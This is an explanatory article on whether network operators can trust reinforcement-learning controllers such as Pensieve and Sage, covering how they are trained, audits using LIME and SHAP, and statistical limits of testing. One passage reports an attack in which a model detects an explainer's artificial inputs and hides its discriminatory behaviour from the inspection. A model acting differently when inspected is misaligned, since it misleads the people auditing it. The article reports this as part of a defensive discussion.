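# What network operators need to know before trusting a learned controller

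## Learned network controllers and what operators ask of them

Computer networks depend on decisions that software makes repeatedly. A video player picks a picture quality every few seconds, a server sets the speed at which it sends data, and a mobile base station divides its radio capacity among nearby phones. For most of the history of networking, engineers wrote the rules for these decisions, called heuristics, by hand. More recently, researchers have built learned controllers, which are programs that acquire the rule through training, usually with a neural network and reinforcement learning. A controller's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the action it takes.

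Learned controllers often outperform heuristics in published tests, but the researchers who build them say operators have been slow to hand over control. Operators here are the organisations that run networks and the services on top of them.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) presented Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bit rates, where a higher bit rate means a better picture and a larger file. The viewer's player downloads the chunks in order into a buffer and plays them from there. Choosing the bit rate before each download is called adaptive bitrate (ABR) selection. If the bit rate is too high, the buffer empties and the picture freezes, and if it is too low, the viewer gets a worse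 picture than the network could have carried. Pensieve's test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds each and six bit rates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second (Kbps).

Reinforcement learning treats such a task as a repeated exchange between a controller and its environment. At step t the controller receives a description of the current situation, the state s_t, and selects an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r_t. For Pensieve a step is one chunk, the action is a bit rate, and the environment is the network together with the player. The state consists of 25 numbers:

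| Input | Count |
|---|---|
| Throughput measured during each of the past eight chunks | 8 |
| Download time of each of those chunks | 8 |
| Size of the next chunk at each of the six bit rates | 6 |
| Seconds of video in the buffer | 1 |
| Chunks left in the video | 1 |
| Bit rate of the last chunk | 1 |

A neural network turns these 25 numbers into six probabilities, one for each bit rate, and the player picks its next bit rate at random using these probabilities. Pensieve's policy is therefore a probability distribution over six actions for each state.

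The reward comes from a score for the whole viewing session, the quality of experience (QoE). Mao and colleagues took its general form from earlier work on ABR:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bit rate of chunk n, and q(Rₙ) is the picture quality the viewer gets. In the simplest version, q(R) is R in megabits per second (Mbps), so higher bit rates increase the sum. Tₙ is how many seconds playback stalls while chunk n downloads. The weight μ is 4.3 in this version, so one second of stalling cancels a whole chunk at the top quality. The last sum subtracts the size of every change in quality, up or down, because viewers dislike a picture that keeps changing.

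A controller has to plan ahead, because one that maximised only the next reward would never have a reason to raise the quality. Suppose the last chunk came at 1200 Kbps. Another chunk at 1200 Kbps adds 1.2 to the score. A chunk at 2850 Kbps adds 2.85 but loses 1.65 for the change in bitrate, which also leaves 1.2. The higher bitrate improves the score only from the following chunk onwards, and only if the network can sustain it, since a stall of half a second would subtract 2.15.

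Training therefore maximises the expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than early ones. Pensieve uses γ = 0.99, so a reward at the end of the 48-chunk video still has 62 percent of its weight when the controller chooses the first chunk. Mao and colleagues illustrated the effect with a version of the QoE score that strongly favours high definition. Pensieve first requested chunks at 300 Kbps to fill the buffer, then jumped to 1850 Kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. robustMPC, a strong heuristic that plans five chunks ahead, hovered between the lowest quality and the lowest high-definition quality.

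The policy itself emerges from trial and error in a simulator. The simulator replays traces, which are recordings of network conditions over time, and the half-trained network picks bit rates for simulated downloads. After each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α Σ ∇θ log πθ(sₜ, aₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ)

πθ(sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the current policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A is the advantage, which is how much the action's return exceeded the policy's average return from the same state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others become less probable. A second neural network, used only during training, estimates the average return. An extra term rewards randomness in the policy, heavily at the start and less later, so that the controller tries many options before it settles on a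 policy. The simulator processes 100 hours of video in ten minutes, and a training run took about four hours.

In its tests, Pensieve raised average QoE by 12 to 25 percent over the best existing scheme. The main test traces came from the same two collections as the training traces, American broadband and Norwegian 3G. Mao and colleagues had removed every trace whose throughput averaged at least 6 Mbps or ever fell to 0.2 Mbps, to exclude cases where the choice of bit rate is trivial or no bit rate works. Pensieve also performed best on three live networks, with ten viewings per scheme on each.

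### Congestion control

The same method applies to congestion control, the task of setting how fast each sender puts data onto shared links. A sender has to infer network conditions from how late acknowledgements arrive and how many are missing. Cubic, the default in Linux, is a heuristic that raises its rate until packets go missing and then cuts it. BBR, another heuristic, sets its rate from estimates of the narrowest link's capacity and the travel time along the path, as *Fair-Aurora* (2026) explains. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a controller called Aurora. Its state is a short history of statistics on delay and unacknowledged packets, its action is a change in the sending rate, and its reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss. They motivated the approach with a link that dropped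 1 percent of packets at random. Cubic treated every loss as a sign of congestion and left much of the link idle, while a learned controller kept it busy. Later learned controllers include Orca and Sage, which *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) compares with Cubic and the third version of BBR. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, derived Sage's policy from the behaviour of existing heuristics.

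All of these controllers work in a closed loop, where each action changes the network and so changes the next input. Downloading a large chunk drains the buffer that Pensieve reads before its next decision, and a burst of packets from Aurora fills the queue whose delay it then measures. One poor action can therefore lead the controller into states it would never otherwise have reached.

### Three questions that inputs and outputs leave open

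An operator can always run a trained controller and record its inputs and outputs. In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) did this with Pensieve on 142 traces and learned a good deal about its behavior. But they ended with three open issues that, in their view, matter to operators and that nobody can settle from inputs and outputs alone.

Their list begins with outliers. The concern is a performance cliff, where a small change in conditions causes a large loss of performance. Dethise and colleagues gave the hypothetical case of a controller that overreacts to a slight rise in measured throughput and jumps to a bit rate that the network cannot sustain. One could look for cliffs by searching for small changes in the input that cause large changes in the decision, but there are too many combinations to check them all. If each of Pensieve's 25 inputs could take only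 ten values, there would be 10²⁵ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 300 million years.

In practice, operators need to know about more than outliers. They need to know the controller's failure regions, the sets of conditions in which it does much worse than is achievable. A jump in the controller's decision may be harmless, since bit rates come in steps and every controller has to switch somewhere. A controller can also perform poorly across a broad range of conditions without any jump.

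The next issue is stability and adaptation. The controller should settle when the network is steady and respond when the network changes. Dethise and colleagues saw no way to guarantee either in advance and could only suggest monitoring the controller in use. Aurora's tests illustrate the difficulty. Jay and colleagues trained it on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, and it worked well at up to 128 Mbps. They also trained it on delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds, but it did badly at 1 millisecond because real packet processing in the test set-up added timing noise that the training simulator lacked. Nobody could have predicted these two results from the training ranges. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift, and on a telecom network it never stops. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists traffic patterns, user behaviour, topology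 and service requirements among the things that keep changing. The operator's question here is about correctness, meaning whether the controller meets precise requirements, such as never lowering the bit rate when throughput rises, in conditions it has not yet seen.

The remaining issue is whether training went far enough. The update rule above moves the policy in small steps towards higher reward, so the policy can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change improves it although a quite different policy would score higher. Dethise and colleagues wanted ways to detect that a policy is suboptimal, to notice during training that it is stuck, and to guide it towards a better one. Operators want to know whether training reached the policy it should have, or was stopped too early or in the wrong place.

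A log of decisions does not show whether a better policy exists, because it contains no record of that policy. Comparing a controller with a known optimum can also mislead. Mao and colleagues calculated the best possible score for each test trace with full knowledge of the future, and Pensieve fell 9.6 to 14.3 percent short of it. Most of that shortfall may come from not knowing the future, rather than from flaws in Pensieve's policy. In a simplified simulation, where they could also compute the best policy *without* knowledge of the future, Pensieve came within 0.2 percent of that policy. They could not repeat this calculation for real traces, because nobody knows the random process that generated them.

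### What the operator stands to lose

These questions matter more to an operator than to a researcher because the operator is responsible for outages. In the 2023 position paper *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)*, Willinger, Gupta and colleagues write that a wrong decision on network performance or security can lead to lost revenue, cancelled service contracts, dissatisfied customers, and the shutdown of business-critical services. They say that an operator trusts a system when she is comfortable relinquishing control to it. By that definition, good test scores are at most part of trust, because she also has to know what she will do when the system goes wrong.

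Engineers can usually tell how to adjust a heuristic controller. For example, one of the adaptive bitrate (ABR) rules against which Mao and colleagues tested Pensieve tries to keep at least 5 seconds of video in the buffer and picks the highest bit rate once there are more than 15 seconds. If viewers complain about stalls, an engineer can quickly raise these two thresholds and predict roughly what will happen. Pensieve has no such thresholds to adjust, because its behaviour is spread over the weights of a neural network, none of which represents a buffer level.

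According to *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), engineers have difficulty finding the faulty component when a neural controller misbehaves, and when they do find a weakness, they do not know how to redesign the neural network to remove it. Temporary adjustments are just as difficult. An operator who wants to move one flow of traffic off a particular link cannot tell where to send it without disrupting the rest of the routing plan. The size of the software is also a problem. In the paper's measurements, a neural ABR controller on mobile clients added around 10 seconds to page load time. A smaller program might reduce that delay, but a better understanding of the policy would not do so by itself.

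### How reluctant operators are

Researchers often say that operators are reluctant to use learned controllers, but they say it with more confidence than the evidence supports. Meng and colleagues, who introduced Metis, a tool for turning neural policies into readable rules, write that operators "firmly hold a general fear" of using such systems for critical deployment, but they surveyed no operators. Willinger and colleagues call operators "very reluctant", also without a survey, and treat the lack of deployment as evidence of a lack of trust. *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, a HotNets workshop paper by Patel, Han and colleagues (2024), says that operators are "often reluctant" and cites only the Metis paper's assertion. Each of the three papers also promotes a tool for explaining neural networks, which gives the researchers a reason to stress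 operators' fear of systems they can't explain. The claim may still be true, since several of these researchers work in or with industry and may well know what operators say in private. But this is testimony, and it doesn't show how widespread the reluctance is.

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover AI tools for running networks in general, with little on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025) reports the answers of 84 people at mobile network operators on AI for fault detection, service monitoring and similar work. Two vendors of such products, Amdocs and RADCOM, commissioned the study. Asked for the biggest obstacle, 37 percent named the complexity of integration, and 24 percent named the accuracy, explainability and trustworthiness of the models. This weakens the inference that operators distrust the systems they don't deploy, since they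 may leave a system unused simply because it does not fit their old equipment.

Brown also reports that 64 percent were unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation, in which software acts on the network without waiting for a person, or planned it only in two to three years. The detailed answers suggest mostly delay rather than refusal. For closed-loop automation and other complex tasks, 33 to 36 percent expected to deploy AI agents within a year and a further 39 to 42 percent within two. To build trust, 58 percent chose to increase automation gradually under human oversight, with a simulated copy of the network for monitoring, and 55 percent used such a copy to test changes first. Explanation methods were near the bottom of the list, which should concern researchers who expect explanations to persuade operators.

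Two further surveys point in different directions. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) found that only 31 percent of IT professionals completely trust the AI tools their organisations use for network management, a result that also underlies EMA's *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026). Many of those who did trust their tools knew that the tools often made mistakes. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment and has an interest in the answer, reports that 80 percent of its 1,396 respondents accept high or full AI autonomy on production networks, but with conditions that include explainability, policy limits and a means to override the system.

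*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) begins with three such questions from an imagined operator. Are there realistic network conditions in which the controller performs far worse than is achievable? How much achievable performance does it lose there? Can she prevent these failures in operation without losing the good performance in normal conditions? The paper presents ReGuard, a system that looks for a controller's failures and corrects them while the controller runs. Because the operator is fictional, her questions are better evidence of what researchers still regard as unsolved than of what any company has asked for. Like the 2019 list, they cover the search for failure regions, but they also cover the size of the loss and a remedy.

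The operator runs a private data centre on BBR and is thinking of replacing it with Sage, whose average results on her own traffic are encouraging. However, Hè and colleagues found that on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 percent lower than BBR's. Sage backed off sharply at each loss. Cubic had done much the same in the example Jay and colleagues used eight years earlier to argue for learned controllers.

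## Inspecting a controller through its inputs and outputs

The simplest way to examine a learned controller is to run it on recorded network conditions and observe what it does. An operator can do this without access to the neural network's weights or knowledge of how the training went. Interpreting the controller's behavior is harder. In *Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neural network that schedules computing jobs. From waiting jobs of length 5, 1, 3 and 10, it picks the job of length 1, and from 9, 2, 7 and 15, it picks the job of length 2. These choices suggest that it always runs the shortest job, but when offered jobs of length 20, 11, 13 and 14, it runs nothing and waits.

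Dethise and colleagues studied Pensieve more systematically in a 2019 paper. They collected thousands of its decisions, looked for patterns, and then changed the inputs to test one of the patterns.

### Replaying the traces and counting the decisions

The researchers used the 142 test traces and the trained copy of Pensieve that its designers had published. Each trace supplied one viewing of the 48-chunk video, for a total of 142 × 48 = 6,816 decisions. For each decision, they recorded the 25 inputs, the policy's six output probabilities and the reward. They also compared the average bandwidth of the test traces with that of the training traces, because a controller may behave oddly just from a lack of training examples. The two distributions were similar, with the largest gap at the 70th percentile (1400 Kbps in the test traces and 1700 Kbps in the training traces).

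Counting Pensieve's actions showed that it chose 750 Kbps 47 percent of the time and the top rate of 4300 Kbps only 3 percent of the time. It almost never chose 1200 or 2850 Kbps, so in practice it used four of its six bit rates. An average QoE score would not show this. The traces don't explain why Pensieve avoided 1200 and 2850 Kbps, since their bandwidth was often close to those rates.

The probabilities also show how random Pensieve's choices are. In 77 percent of decisions the most likely bit rate had a probability above 0.95, and in 90 percent it had a probability above 0.8. In fewer than 1 percent of decisions, no bit rate had a probability above 0.5. Dethise and colleagues call this probability the decision's confidence, but it measures only how random the choice is, and a policy can make a bad choice with a probability of 0.99. In a 48-chunk video, about 11 decisions would have no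 bit rate with a probability above 0.95, so two viewings under identical conditions can still differ.

Next, the researchers grouped the decisions by measured throughput, in steps of 200 Kbps, and averaged the chosen bit rates in each group. The average rose with throughput, as it should. Near 1200 Kbps it was close to 1200 Kbps, even though Pensieve hardly ever requested that rate. On a synthetic trace with a constant bandwidth of 1200 Kbps, Pensieve alternated between the rates on either side, which explained the discrepancy.

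They then measured how much this behavior reduces Pensieve's reward. On a link with constant bandwidth B, the highest possible average reward per chunk is B (in Mbps), which a player would earn by streaming at that rate without stalls or switches. They ran Pensieve for 4,800 decisions at each bandwidth from 300 to 4300 Kbps, in steps of 50, and subtracted its average reward from B. The difference was always below 0.15, and it was no larger around the two missing rates than elsewhere.

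### The 1200 Kbps case in numbers

The QoE formula shows what kind of switching is compatible with so small a loss. The following is arithmetic on the published figures, and it ignores stalls at first. If a share p of the chunks comes at 1850 Kbps and the rest at 750 Kbps, the average is 1200 Kbps when

0.75(1 − p) + 1.85p = 1.2, so p = 0.45 / 1.1 ≈ 0.41.

About 41 percent of the chunks must therefore use the higher rate. Each switch between the two rates lowers the reward by 1.85 − 0.75 = 1.1. With s switches per chunk, the average reward is 1.2 − 1.1s. The loss is below 0.15 only if s is below 0.136, so Pensieve can switch at most about once every seven chunks. If its average bit rate were a little under 1200 Kbps, the shortfall would account for part of the allowed loss, and Pensieve could switch even less often.

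Rapid alternation would be a poor policy. If single chunks at 1850 Kbps were scattered among chunks at 750 Kbps, each chunk at the higher rate would add two switches, and the loss would be about 0.9 per chunk, compared with 0.45 for staying at 750 Kbps. Pensieve therefore has to hold each rate for a run of chunks. At the limit of one switch every seven chunks, a full cycle would be about six chunks at 1850 Kbps followed by nine at 750 Kbps.

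The buffer makes this possible. A four-second chunk at 1850 Kbps takes about 6.2 seconds to download over a 1200 Kbps link, so each one drains the buffer by about 2.2 seconds. To play six of them without a stall, the player needs about 17 seconds of video buffered at the start. The nine lower-bitrate chunks then refill the buffer.

This shows that Pensieve loses little reward on steady links by not using the two missing rates, but it doesn't show why Pensieve stopped using them. The paper's introduction presents the small loss as the reason, but the body presents it only as a conjecture. According to that conjecture, training may have dropped the two rates because a policy without them loses no more than any policy must when it has only a few fixed rates to choose from. That is true at 1000 Kbps, where no available rate fits the link. But at exactly 1200 Kbps, a player that stayed at 1200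 Kbps would lose almost nothing, while Pensieve loses up to an eighth of the achievable reward.

Dethise and colleagues also suggest that a penalty used in training pushed the policy towards fewer actions. This is hard to reconcile with Pensieve's training, which rewards randomness and so should keep more actions in use. Elsewhere they suggest that the missing rates may reflect a local maximum, but they leave a definitive answer outside the scope of their work. Training Pensieve several times from different starting points would help to decide between these explanations, because an accident of one run would probably not recur in the others.

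### Attributing decisions to inputs

The counts say nothing about which of the 25 inputs the decisions depend on. For this the researchers turned to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It explains one decision at a time by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around that decision. (Fitting a readable model to a whole policy is a different technique.)

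The 2019 study left LIME at its default settings for tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the software does with these settings:

1. It divides the range of each input into four bins that hold equal shares of the recorded values.
2. It generates many altered copies of the state. For each input it picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from that bin.
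3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, for example the probability of choosing 1850 Kbps.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is lower when more inputs have left their original bins.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which inputs stayed in their bins.

In symbols, the last step finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β·zᵢ)², with πᵢ = exp(−kᵢ / 2ν²),

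where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for copy i, and zᵢ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs stayed in their bins (plus a constant). The number of inputs that left their bins is kᵢ, and ν sets how quickly the weight falls. Software can add a penalty that keeps the formula short. A coefficient of 0.3 for the buffer means that keeping the buffer in its present bin raises the predicted probability by 0.3.

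Pensieve has six possible actions, so LIME returns six coefficients for every input. Dethise and colleagues added up their absolute values, scaled the totals so that the 25 inputs summed to 1, and averaged over all 6,816 decisions. The highest weights were these:

| Input | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Bit rate of the last chunk | 0.377 |
| Seconds of video in the buffer | 0.184 |
| Latest throughput | 0.154 |
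| Throughput one chunk earlier | 0.028 |
| Download time one chunk earlier | 0.018 |
| Latest download time | 0.018 |
| Throughput seven chunks earlier | 0.017 |

The top three inputs carry 71.5 percent of the weight, compared with 12 percent if it were divided equally. The true concentration may be higher, because noise adds weight to unused inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives an unused input a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, but taking absolute values turns both positive and negative noise into positive weight.

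Pensieve works in a closed loop, so the last bit rate it chose already reflects the throughput and buffer level at earlier steps. LIME changes one recorded state and does not follow the effects through the session. The table is therefore not evidence that Pensieve depends more on its own last decision than on the network.

The researchers also replayed the traces with each low-weight input fixed at its average over the test set. With only the top three inputs intact, the distribution of QoE across the traces was very close to the original. This is the study's strongest evidence about Pensieve's inputs, because it measures the actual policy's performance after a deliberate change and doesn't depend on the accuracy of LIME's formula.

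Still, the result was shown only on these 142 traces. Two distributions can look alike even when the results for individual traces differ, and an input that usually has little effect may have a large one in rare conditions. Dethise and colleagues also suggest that Pensieve would be simpler and quicker to train with fewer inputs. That is plausible, but they did not train such a version, and an input can help during training even if the finished policy hardly depends on it.

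### What the weights do and do not measure

Dethise and colleagues interpret a high weight as a sign that small variations in an input are likely to change the decision. With LIME's default settings, a coefficient instead compares one bin with the other three, and a move to another bin can be a large change. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, points out that binning removes the obvious link with the gradient, the rate at which an output responds to a very small change in an input. Zheng and colleagues computed gradients directly for DeepRM, a neural job scheduler, and found that processor and memory occupancy had little influence on its choices. An operator worried about performance cliffs would want to know the effect of small changes, but LIME can miss a jump within a bin.

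The explanations are also less local than the name suggests. The default ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, which is 3.75 for Pensieve. Each input has a one-in-four chance of staying in its bin, so an average copy keeps only about six of the 25 in place. Even a copy in which all 25 have moved gets 41 percent of the weight of an unaltered one (also a calculated figure). The formula therefore describes the policy's behaviour across much of its input range, including many states very different from the one being explained.

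LIME's binning may explain a pattern that the researchers attributed to Pensieve's policy. When they plotted the weight of the buffer level against the level itself, the points fell into four ranges: 0 to 12 seconds, 12 to 16, 16 to 20, and above 20. They reasoned that Pensieve lowers the bit rate when the buffer is nearly empty and raises it when the buffer is nearly full, while 16 to 20 seconds is a comfortable level at which the buffer hardly affects the choice. But default LIME divides every input into four bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg showed that its explanation depends only on the bins into which the inputs fall, so four ranges could appear for almost any policy. This is an inference from how LIME works. Anyone with the published data could test it by checking whether 12, 16 and 20 seconds divide the recorded buffer levels into quarters.

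The other pattern is that throughput had little weight when it was between 1000 and 1600 Kbps. The researchers had expected these values to affect Pensieve's decisions as much as any others. They guessed that the policy treats throughput in this range as the default and responds only to values outside it, but said they could not confirm this.

LIME could produce the same pattern from a policy that responds to throughput across its whole range. Suppose the probability of a high bit rate is 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent in the four throughput bins, other things being equal. LIME's coefficient for a bin is then the probability in that bin minus the average over the other three, which gives −53, −13, +13 and +53 percentage points. The middle bins get small weights because their probabilities are closer to the average of the others. Pensieve's policy has six actions and may behave differently, but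 the low weight alone does not show that it neglects throughput between 1000 and 1600 Kbps.

### Known limits of LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no linear formula that fits a model whose behaviour is strongly curved even near the input being explained. They proposed measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation. Even when the fit is good, a second run can return different coefficients because LIME draws its copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several sources of uncertainty in the fitting procedure. Drawing more copies reduces the sampling noise but not the effect of the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a coefficient can vanish for certain values of ν, and that an explanation can change completely when an input crosses the edge of a bin. If one edge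 lies at 16 seconds, buffer levels of 15.9 and 16.1 seconds could have very different explanations for the same decision.

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* describes the inputs as the players and the model's output as the prize. SHAP evaluates the model with some inputs kept and the others replaced by background values, such as typical values from the data. An input's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

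A hypothetical controller with two inputs chooses a high bit rate with a probability of 20 percent when both inputs have background values. The probability is 50 percent with only the real throughput, 30 percent with only the real buffer level, and 90 percent with both. Throughput adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45. The buffer level adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. The shares add up to 70, the rise from 20 to 90. Pensieve's 25 inputs have more than 33 million possible subsets, so the software estimates the shares from a sample of them.

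LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, which a dishonest supplier can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that decided solely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and German loan applicants. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The combined program made the discriminatory decision for real inputs and a harmless one for artificial inputs.

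LIME, run without binning, then named the harmless feature as the most important one for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91 percent of cases in the third. The attack on SHAP worked in 84 to 100 percent of cases, but it succeeded less often when the harmless decision depended on two features. On real inputs, the program built to fool SHAP agreed with the original classifier only 75 to 91 percent of the time, while the one built to fool LIME always agreed with it. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend both methods against such attacks.

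An operator who buys a controller from a vendor has some reason to worry about deliberate manipulation, but the same weakness affects controllers built in good faith. LIME samples each input independently, so it can combine a throughput of 4 Mbps with a ten-second download time for a 300 Kbps chunk, which would take about 0.3 seconds to download at that throughput. Pensieve's training never included such a state, so nothing has shaped its response there. LIME's explanation still mixes these responses with responses to states that can occur.

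Better sampling would not remove every difficulty. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as in the example above. It is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, the paper proves that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems do not cover LIME, which the researchers tested only in experiments.

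This can happen, for example, with a controller whose only input is throughput. SHAP's attribution is then the bit rate the controller chooses at the current throughput minus its average bit rate over the background values. Two policies can match on both bit rates even though one raises the bit rate when throughput increases slightly and the other lowers it. The operator cannot tell from the attribution which policy she has. The theorems prove that the methods can fail in this way, not that they fail for every model and every question.

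Correlated inputs are also difficult to rank reliably. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete (ordering every pair of inputs) all at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that order the inputs differently. Pensieve's throughput and download-time inputs are closely related because each download time depends on the throughput. In the published copy, the latest throughput has about nine times the weight of the latest download time, but another training run might reverse their order without reducing QoE. The ranking applies only to one trained copy, so an operator who retrains the controller would have to compute it again.

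An input can also receive high weight without carrying useful information on its own. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME and SHAP both give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity of interest but help a model correct another input. For example, the size of a downloaded file is unrelated to network speed, but a model can use it to estimate speed from download time. An engineer who removed file size as irrelevant would make the model less accurate.

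Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Replacing Pensieve's inputs with constants was one such test. To find out whether Pensieve ever lowers the bit rate when throughput rises, an operator could take the 6,816 recorded states, increase the latest throughput in each by 10 percent, adjust the matching download time, and compare the average bit rate before and after. This takes 6,816 more runs of a small neural network and gives a direct answer for those states and that change.

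## Why inputs and outputs leave the operator's questions open

The three open issues that Dethise and colleagues listed are hard for different reasons. More computing time would help an operator search for outliers, but it might not help her detect a local maximum at all, because a policy can be mediocre in every state without looking wrong in any of them. How much she can learn also depends on what she is allowed to do with the controller.

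### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the operator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive logs | Read the states, actions and rewards of past sessions | Counting how often Pensieve chose each bit rate |
| Chosen queries | Give the policy any state and read its answer | Running LIME's altered copies of a state |
| Closed-loop experiments | Set the network conditions and let the controller act | Streaming over a synthetic link of 1200 Kbps |
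| The neural network's weights | Calculate with the policy itself | Computing gradients for the job scheduler DeepRM |

Dethise and colleagues used logs, queries and closed-loop runs, but an operator may have less access. A vendor that runs the controller as a service might provide only logs, while one that ships a program also lets her query it. With a query, she can test the controller on a state that never occurs in her logs. In a closed-loop experiment, she can also see where the controller's own actions lead, which she can't learn from a single query.

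### What a clean record is worth

Passive logs are a small sample of a policy's behaviour. For Pensieve, the logs contain 6,816 decisions, while dividing each input into ten levels gives 10²⁵ combinations. Most of these combinations are rare or cannot occur, so the logs are better than this comparison suggests. An operator who only wants to know how often the controller will fail on her traffic can estimate that from a random sample, however many combinations there are.

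Suppose the controller fails in a share p of all viewings, and the operator observes n independent viewings without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of a zero complication rate, provided the sample is larger than 30. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large n.

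If Pensieve ran on all 142 test traces without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/142, or 2.1 percent. If it had no failures in ten viewings, the number it had on each live network, the bound would be 26 percent by the exact formula. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 viewings without a failure. That is 1,600 hours of Pensieve's test video, which its simulator could process in less than three hours. Collecting 30,000 independent recordings of her network would be harder. Replaying the same 142 traces 211 times would not be enough, because it adds no new conditions.

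It is tempting to count decisions instead. With 6,816 clean decisions, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.044 percent per decision. But the 48 decisions in a viewing share one network, and each inherits the buffer level and the bit rate that the previous one left behind. If ρ is the correlation between failures within a viewing and m is the number of decisions in it, a standard approximation from survey statistics puts the effective sample size at

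n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If decisions within a trace have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 6,816 decisions are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. If they are perfectly correlated, that number falls to 142, one per trace. Even 142 is too high if the traces are related to one another, for example because several come from the same bus route.

The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions from which the traces came. Suppose 1 percent of the links have a certain fault, and the controller always fails on those links and nowhere else. The probability that 142 traces include no such link is 0.99¹⁴², or 24 percent, so the operator could see a clean record. Her bound of 2.1 percent would still be correct. If new equipment then spreads the fault to 30 percent of the links, the failure rate rises to 30 percent, even though the policy has not changed. A clean record provides no bound for conditions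 that never enter the test. No trace in Pensieve's test set ever fell to 0.2 Mbps, so no number of clean viewings on it would bound the failure rate on links that do.

### Policies that agree on the record

Even if the network doesn't change, an operator can't determine from a log how the policy will behave in states the log doesn't include. For any policy and any list of recorded states, there is another policy that gives the same outputs on the list and different outputs elsewhere, and the operator can't use the log to tell the two apart. This logical possibility need not worry an operator much if only contrived policies behave that way, but it matters in practice if ordinary training produces them.

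D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it often does. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on fresh data from the training conditions. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. In the early stages infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data reveal only this difference. An infection with D = 1 and β = 1.1 therefore looks the same at first as one with D = 20 and β = 0.15, since both grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. By the standard formula for this model, the one-day infection peaks with 0.4 percent of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day infection with 30 percent. (These values are only an illustration.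 The paper's own simulation also produced forecasts orders of magnitude apart from identical early fits.)

The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On standard test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. In another experiment, ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on pictures from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test.

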